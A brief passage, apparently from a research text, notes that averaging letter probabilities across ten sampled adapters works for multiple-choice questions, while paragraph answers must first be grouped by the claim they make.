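Results on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to longer answers. When a question has four options, we can average the probabilities that ten sampled adapters assign to each letter. If the adapters generate paragraphs instead, all ten may differ, and we have to decide which ones make the same claim before combining them.
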